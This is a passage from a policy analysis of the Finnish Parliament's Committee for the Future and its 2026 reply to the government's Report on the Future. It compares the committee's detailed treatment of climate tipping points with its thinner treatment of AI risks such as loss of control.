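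To "promote" a law requires less than to propose one, so a government could commission a study, do nothing more, and still claim to have complied. According to Eduskunta's record of the debate, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said the law was at least worth examining but the work would need resources, and suggested that starting a study could be the first step.

The members did not rely on him. Harakka told the plenary that all the political groups on the committee were drafting a bill together. The committee cannot bring its own matters to the plenary, but its members can submit a bill as individuals. The bill will lapse if Parliament has not finished with it by the next election, in April 2027. Parliament also seldom passes bills that do not come from the government.

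The content of the law is still undecided. The experts who advised the committee agreed that elections, budgets and the news all push politicians towards the present, but they raised several difficulties with using a law to correct this (pp. 13–14). A light framework law might be a façade. It might also leave supervision to the authorities alone, and a single authority or court could take a one-sided view of what people not yet born would want. Future generations will also disagree among themselves, and their interests should not automatically outrank those of people alive today. The experts wanted Parliament to keep a role in weighing these interests, and they wanted more time for drafting laws.

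Such a law could require officials to consider whether the harm from each bill could be undone, a question the technology surveys rarely answered. It would do less about AI, because if a foreign company released a dangerous system and nobody proposed a bill, officials would have nothing to assess. To deal with such cases, the law would also have to require regular reports on dangers that existing legislation does not cover.

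The resolution also expects the law to strengthen young people's faith in the future, help people start families, and protect the fundamental rights of future generations with regard to other species and the limits of the planet. The worry about young people is well founded. As Harakka reminded the plenary, the share of young people who were optimistic about their own future fell from 80 to 61 per cent in the national Youth Barometer of 2024. But a duty to assess bills is an odd way to raise the birth rate, and a law with so many purposes is hard to evaluate.

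### Changing the order of the two parts

At present the government presents the broad analysis first and the report on a theme later in the same term. This timing wastes much of the work. The officials' review of the drivers was about two years old when Parliament replied to the report. The government planned to deliver the second part, with its measures, by the end of the spring session of 2026, less than a year before the election, so the next government would inherit most of the measures without having chosen them.

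The analysis would still come before the theme, but Parliament now wants it about a year before an election, so that all the parties can use it in their programmes and then in the negotiations to form a government. The new coalition would choose its theme in those negotiations and publish the theme report at once, leaving most of the term to carry it out.

Orpo supported the idea, saying that such a background paper would have been very valuable when he led the last government negotiations and might also influence the parties' election goals. Harakka expected it to test each government programme against the distant future as soon as the parties had written the programme.

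The new timetable cannot take full effect until the next decade. The analysis is due a year before an election, which for the April 2027 election meant April 2026, but Parliament did not adopt the resolution until the end of May. The government elected in 2027 could give its theme report early in its term, and the first analysis would be due around the spring of 2030. For the 2027 election, the parties will have to rely on the existing report and any updates from the ministries.

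The change has a drawback for fast-moving subjects. An analysis published a year before an election would be at least a year old when the negotiators read it, and by then a chapter on AI might be of little use. The ministries' continuous monitoring, for which the government is building a digital platform, could solve this if somebody wrote a short update in the last weeks before the vote, but the resolution does not call for one.

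### What became of earlier replies

In the 2015–2019 term the government devoted its Report on the Future to the transformation of work, so AI was bound to appear mainly as a force in the labour market, as it still did in some of the evidence of 2026. In 2019 Parliament made a broader demand. According to a speaker in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025), the minutes of a plenary debate on the latest report, Parliament required the government to prepare for lasting changes in the world by drawing up scenarios and ways of operating, and to prepare for undesirable developments too. As the speaker described it, the demand did not single out any technology.

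The committee's 2022 reply answered a government report on the Finland of coming generations. In 2026 the committee quoted two resolutions from that reply (pp. 36–37), neither of which mentions AI. One concerned foresight and the assessment of laws. The other required the government to strengthen trust, tolerance and democracy through open discussion of long-term questions, before and after each report. The members' short history of their AI work cites no earlier reply, which suggests that those replies contained little about AI. The 2026 reply has one resolution on AI, and it is vague.

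The older demands show that a resolution can work. Parliament asked for scenarios in 2019 and got them in 2025. Officials from all the ministries prepared the latest report together, in line with the resolutions of 2022, and the experts told the committee that the government had respected Parliament's wishes about the process. But Krista Mikkonen of the Greens, a committee member, told the plenary that when the committee asked the ministries what they had done about its earlier resolutions, some did not know the resolutions existed.

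The two accounts are compatible. The Prime Minister's Office runs the Report on the Future, so it reads Parliament's response and can change the next report itself. But it has to pass demands about policy on to a ministry with its own priorities, where there may be nobody who feels responsible for them. If this pattern holds, the new timetable has a good chance of being adopted. The resolution on AI is much more likely to come to nothing, because it needs several ministries to act and names none.

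### The second part and the government's response

The second part of the current report is meant to turn one leading theme into concrete measures. If the government keeps to its plan, the committee will have the autumn session of 2026 and the first weeks of 2027 to hear experts and reply. That is less time than it took over the first part, and its members will be campaigning for re-election. If the theme leaves room for it, the reply will also be the committee's last chance this term to say which ministry should act on the demand on AI and by when.

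Orpo's speech on 27 May was the government's first response to the resolutions. He backed the change of order, offered a study of the law on future generations and made no promise about the other six. The formal response comes in the government's annual report, where the government can also propose that Parliament close resolutions that need no further work. The report on 2026 is due in spring 2027, around the time of the election, so a newly elected Parliament will decide whether the answers are good enough.

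## How the treatment of AI compares with climate tipping points and other risk assessments

While the committee was hearing experts on AI, it was also studying the crossing of climate tipping points, another danger that could be extreme and irreversible. The same members and the same two officials handled both subjects within a few weeks of each other.

In autumn 2025, several experts told the committee that the government underplayed ecological tipping points and had not traced how a sudden change could set off a chain of failures across society. Seppälä (2025) was less critical, finding in *Lausunto*, the Finnish Climate Panel's statement to the Environment Committee, that the scenarios covered climate fairly fully.

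The members sided with the critics and made the long-term effects of ecological crisis one of their themes for the spring. They asked Janne Hukkinen, emeritus professor of environmental policy at the University of Helsinki, for an opinion on how such a crisis could affect Finns in 25 to 50 years. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta records that the opinion arrived by 6 February 2026 through a steering group on "eco-everyday life", part of the committee's own projects. At its meeting that day, the committee decided to hear specialists in food and health based on Hukkinen's work. On 11 March it questioned Heikki Hiilamo of the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, Pasi Vainikka of LUT University and Minna Kaljonen of the Finnish Environment Institute (Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 10/2026 vp*, 2026).

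### Three ecological scenarios

Hukkinen described three cases: global warming of more than four degrees, the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, and a halt of the Atlantic overturning current. The committee report summarises them together with the food and health specialists' additions, so it is not always clear who contributed which effect.

**Four degrees.** Finland warms faster than the world on average, especially in winter, partly because melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. Heavy rain, storms, ice storms, heatwaves and droughts become more common, and everyday life gradually becomes easier to disrupt. Bad weather could strike Finnish farms and the world's main growing regions at the same time, causing several serious national disruptions by 2050. Five crops supply 60 per cent of the world's calories, so a change in growing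 conditions for wheat alone would matter everywhere. People in sparsely populated areas might be used to power cuts lasting weeks. Water and waste services could also stop for weeks, and diseases spread by water and ticks would increase (p. 28).

**Collapse of the ice sheets.** Much of the West Antarctic ice rests on a seabed that deepens inland. As warm water melts the edge, the ice retreats into deeper water, where it is thicker and flows out faster, which can sustain the retreat. Hukkinen considered a sudden sea level rise of 1–2 metres. Small coastal settlements in Finland would begin to empty, larger towns would need enormous flood defences, and some homes would become practically uninsurable. Floods would cause mould and contaminate drinking water. Food production would suffer much as in the four-degree case, with the added cost of securing storage, transport and distribution during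 disruptions (pp. 27, 29).

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. Meltwater and rain dilute the surface, so less water sinks and the current slows. A slower current brings less salt north, which dilutes the surface further. According to a written question by members of Parliament, published by Eduskunta, the current may have two stable states, so it might not restart after stopping, even if people halted and reversed the warming.

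Finland would then face either severe cooling or extreme swings in weather, depending on how much the planet had warmed in the meantime. In the cold version, farmers in central Finland would grow almost no cereals or other seed crops, though some grass-based livestock farming could continue in the south. Imports could not replace the lost harvest if other growing regions were failing too. Long winter power cuts could disrupt laboratories and vaccine supplies, although tick-borne diseases might become less common (p. 29). The committee says little about housing in this case, but much colder winters and unreliable electricity would cause problems there too.

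The summary is inconsistent about southern Finland. According to one sentence, oil crops, sugar beet and legumes would probably still succeed there with old varieties suited to short summers, but according to the next, hardly anyone would grow legumes or oil crops even in the south. The intended meaning may be that only cereals would succeed.

### How the scenarios hold up

The committee reports that Hukkinen gave no quantitative risk estimates for the three cases (p. 28). The only judgement of likelihood is that the most severe rapid collapse of the ice is very unlikely within 25 to 50 years.

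The committee calls the 1–2 metre rise in sea level "moderate", which is misleading. The rise is moderate compared with a complete collapse of the ice sheets, since losing the Greenland ice alone would raise the oceans by about seven metres. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely global rise of roughly 0.3 to 1 metre by 2100, depending on emissions, and could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by then. A rise of that size within 50 years would be extreme.

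Finland would also see less sea level rise than most countries. Its land is still rising after the last ice age, by nearly a centimetre a year on parts of the west coast, which would offset more than 40 centimetres of sea level rise in 50 years. As Greenland lost ice, its gravitational pull on the surrounding sea would weaken, so the water would rise less in the Nordic countries than the global average. Melting in West Antarctica would not reduce the rise there in this way. The committee's summary mentions neither the rising land nor the gravitational effect.

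Better information was available on the likelihood that the Atlantic current would halt. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's press release *Nordic report on the impacts of AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026) describes a halt as unlikely but possible even at relatively low levels of warming. It announced the Nordic Council of Ministers' report *A Nordic Perspective on AMOC Tipping* (2026), which followed a workshop held partly because of a 2024 letter warning that the risk was larger than previously assumed. The report came out on 5 February, the day before the committee received Hukkinen's opinion, but the members did not cite it in April.

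The hearings improved on the opinion by letting specialists test its remedies. In her written statement, *Kirjallinen asiantuntijalausunto*, Kaljonen (2026) accepted Hukkinen's case for new ways of making food but warned that they could create new dependence on energy and capital and leave production in fewer hands. Factory-made protein also needs electricity, which is a problem in a future with power cuts lasting weeks. Carbohydrates, which supply most of the energy people need, are harder to replace than protein, and the committee noted that it may not be possible to produce them artificially fast enough or on a large enough scale.

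Kaljonen preferred to reduce existing dependence on imports. Finland still imported ammonia for fertiliser from Russia, and about 80 per cent of the supplementary protein in animal feed came from abroad. Finland grew only 54 per cent of the legumes it used. She recommended growing more of them because they fix their own nitrogen and need less fertiliser. This is good advice for a warmer Finland but might fail in a colder one, where legumes hardly grow. The members recognised this problem and wrote that different species succeed in different crises and that farming therefore needs alternative methods (p. 34).

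### The same five questions for AI

| Question | Ecological crisis | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named? | Yes, in three separate scenarios | False content, lost jobs and threats to social peace, but not loss of control |
| How would it happen? | From melting ice or extreme weather to failed harvests and power cuts | Described in the experts' scenario for 2035, mostly absent from the members' conclusions |
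| Likelihood or severity? | No probabilities, but concrete effects on households | No probabilities, and few effects beyond jobs and false content |
| Could it be undone? | The members call change beyond a tipping point irreversible | Not discussed by the members |
| Action? | Adapt food supply and critical functions, and keep working to solve the crises | Improve preparedness |

The committee looked more closely at how climate tipping points would affect daily life than at how AI would. Members had a description of the physical change in the climate and then asked a health researcher and food researchers what its effects would be. For AI, they had a scenario in which self-developing systems serve and attack society, but the minutes record no hearing at which other specialists were asked to work through its consequences. The committee gave no probabilities for either danger, although it asked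 the government to assess probabilities more systematically.

On 11 March members of the committee asked Kaljonen, a food researcher, for a further account of the current state of antibiotic resistance. But the minutes of the AI hearing on 25 February list no follow-up request.

Parliament's demands on AI and on ecological crises also differ, though both are vague. It wants the government to keep working to solve ecological crises as well as adapt to them, but does not ask the same for AI.

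### Waiting for proof

The committee's best passage on irreversible harm is about the climate. The members wrote that the most treacherous difficulty is not knowing when people are crossing a critical tipping point. "If we wait until the change is scientifically proven, we are late," they wrote, because the change will already have happened (p. 33).

The argument depends on three conditions: nobody can see the threshold clearly in advance, the change speeds up once the threshold is crossed, and people cannot reverse the change. If all three hold, conclusive evidence appears at the same time as the harm.

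The members did not apply this reasoning to AI. In their general remarks on an age of constant crises, they called for the ability to make decisions under uncertainty and wrote that wild cards are no longer so wild (p. 32). The only remark about AI in that passage concerns telling lies from facts, though a generous reader could take the call for deciding under uncertainty to cover AI as well.

Some AI dangers meet the conditions fairly well. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that contain what the model has learned, the company cannot recall the copies. If someone then finds a way to make the model help with a biological weapon, the developer can correct only later versions. Self-developing systems might meet the condition about speed, since each improvement could help produce the next.

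In other respects, AI is easier to control than the Atlantic current. Developers can test a model before release and decide not to release it, whereas the ocean responds to emissions already in the air and no one can directly keep the current going. But AI leaves less warning time. The current would probably take decades to wind down, while the committee wrote that AI's abilities were changing from month to month.

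Precaution also needs evidence, or it would justify expensive measures against any imaginable danger. The evidence on the Atlantic current comes from physics and from ice cores and sediments, which show that the circulation changed abruptly during the last ice age. In answer to a question from Atte Harjanne of the Greens and others, the government referred to sixteen parts of the climate system in which researchers have identified a tipping point (Eduskunta, 2026). There is no comparable record of people permanently losing control of an advanced AI system, so specialists rely on experiments, arguments about incentives and one another's judgement.

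That difference justifies different levels of confidence, and perhaps cheaper measures for AI. It does not explain why the members asked for better monitoring of nature but nothing similar for AI, since uncertainty is a reason to monitor.

### What others had written by spring 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out on 3 February, three weeks before the committee's first AI hearing. It assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report served as background for the Delhi summit, which the committee's deputy chair attended.

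The report discusses eight kinds of risk. Six came up in some form at the committee's hearings: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and people's loss of independent judgement. The other two, loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, have the clearest route to a catastrophe. The scenario for 2035 came close to loss of control, but the systems in it still did what somebody wanted.

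Bengio and his colleagues judged that current AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not enough to bring it about, and reported that experts disagree widely about its likelihood. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for strong evidence can leave society exposed. The committee's argument about tipping points is similar but does not include the risk of acting too early.

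The committee covered some topics that an international report could not, such as young people's job prospects in Finland and how the country might use its position in 6G.

In Finland's *National Risk Assessment* (2023), published by the Ministry of the Interior, ministries and agencies describe events that could disrupt the country, such as military force, a pandemic or a long power cut, and estimate their likelihood and effects on the vital functions of society. The committee could have benefited from the same discipline, which its members asked for in the Report on the Future. But the assessment covers only the next few years, is built around recognised kinds of emergency, and has no scenario for loss of control over AI. The committee's 25- to 50-year view is better suited to slow or unfamiliar dangers, including the halt of an ocean current.

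The oldest comparison is *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), which Sebastian Farquhar, John Halstead and colleagues at the Global Priorities Project in Oxford wrote with support from Finland's foreign ministry. The ministry's support did not make the findings Finnish policy. The report covers risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and AI.

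Farquhar and his colleagues argued that countries neglect existential risks because safety is a global public good. Finland has less than a thousandth of the world's population, so a government that counts only benefits to Finns will ignore nearly all the value of preventing a global catastrophe. Future generations, who would lose the most, have no vote. They recommended rules for research on deliberately altering the climate, international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and wider diplomatic support for reducing existential risk.

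Farquhar and his colleagues made no separate recommendation on AI, so the committee was not ignoring an earlier Finnish plan for it. But it did not use an approach to catastrophic risk that a Finnish ministry had helped to develop. Its 2026 report discusses the interests of future generations at length without naming any technological event that could prevent those generations from existing. The committee's account of climate change is far easier for a voter to picture, though Farquhar and his colleagues were writing for diplomats and had no reason to cover local effects such as whether oil crops would grow near Tampere.

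### The case against worrying about extreme AI risk

Some researchers would say the committee got the balance about right. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change their procedures, laws and habits before they can use it for important work.

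They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do great damage only if people give it access to money, machines or networks. A company that hands a critical process to unreliable software usually suffers for it. People can keep control with familiar means such as audits, restricted permissions and ways to shut a process down. On this view, loss of control would require a long series of careless decisions, with opportunities to notice and correct them.

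They object to drastic precautions on practical grounds, because restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would increase dependence on those companies, and one failure could affect everyone. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. The committee's anonymous expert body reached a very similar conclusion about suppliers. A sceptic could say that the resolution on preparedness is the right policy but too vague.

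This is a strong argument against treating a speculative danger as settled. Its weakness is that it assumes organisations will be slow and careful where it matters. Competition may push them to hand over access before they understand the system, as in the scenario's race between attackers and defenders. Resilience also has to cover the possibility that recovery fails, which is the concern with irreversible harm.

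Even a convinced sceptic has little reason to object to modest precautions. Staff in a power station can practise running it without AI, and an agency can keep a tested older version of its software. These measures also help after an ordinary breakdown. The members would not have needed to settle the argument about extreme risk to recommend them.

### Why the committee treated the two subjects differently

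Finland's small size does little to explain why the committee treated AI differently from climate tipping points. Finland emits roughly a thousandth of the world's greenhouse gases and cannot keep the Atlantic current moving by itself, yet the committee described what a halt would do and asked the government to keep working on ecological crises. Having little influence may limit what a small country promises to achieve, but it does not justify leaving a danger out of the analysis. If anything, a country has more need to understand a disaster it cannot prevent.

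The choice of witnesses is a much more plausible explanation for the gap. In the autumn, several experts had said that ecological tipping points were underplayed, and a steering group on ecological change in everyday life was already at work. Nobody is on record as making an equally specific complaint about loss of control, and the AI witnesses came mostly from cyber security and hybrid threats. The members then asked each group about what it knew. But they had approved the witness list, so this explanation doesn't excuse the gap. One specialist in testing advanced models could have told them which of the eight risks they were missing.

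Doubt about the evidence probably does not explain the members' treatment of AI, because they would likely have mentioned it, for example by noting that experts disagree on whether people could lose control. They did write that AI involves many false expectations (p. 35), and the case for climate tipping points is stronger. The lack of a probability cannot explain it either, because the members accepted ecological scenarios without probabilities.

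Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that explains how to do so lists loss of control among these risks.

The division of labour among committees and ministries does not convincingly explain the different treatment of AI and climate risks. The Committee for the Future studied the harvest even though farming belongs to the Agriculture and Forestry Committee and climate policy to the Environment Committee. Both sent opinions drawing attention to the climate danger. In its opinion, published by Eduskunta, the Environment Committee reminded the Committee for the Future that the government had included an ice age in Europe among its wild cards. It also cited a World Economic Forum ranking of the greatest risks of the next ten years, in which extreme weather, the loss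 of ecosystems and critical changes in the Earth's systems took the top three places and harmful outcomes of AI came sixth. The Commerce Committee, which is responsible for technology, had notified the Committee for the Future by 6 February that it would take no action on the report.

No other committee pressed the point on AI, which partly explains the gap. But the Committee for the Future exists to take up questions that fall between the other committees' remits. If it repeats only what they have raised, it will miss dangers that no ministry or committee yet regards as its responsibility.

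Members who want to fill the gap can act before the next Report on the Future. Harjanne and his co-signatories got a minister's answer on the Atlantic current by submitting a written question, and any member can do the same on AI. EU civil protection rules also require Finland to send the Commission a summary of its risk assessment every three years, with the next due by the end of 2026. If the Ministry of the Interior added a scenario to the assessment in which an essential service could neither trust its AI nor quickly do without it, officials would have to estimate the likelihood and the damage, as they do for a power cut.
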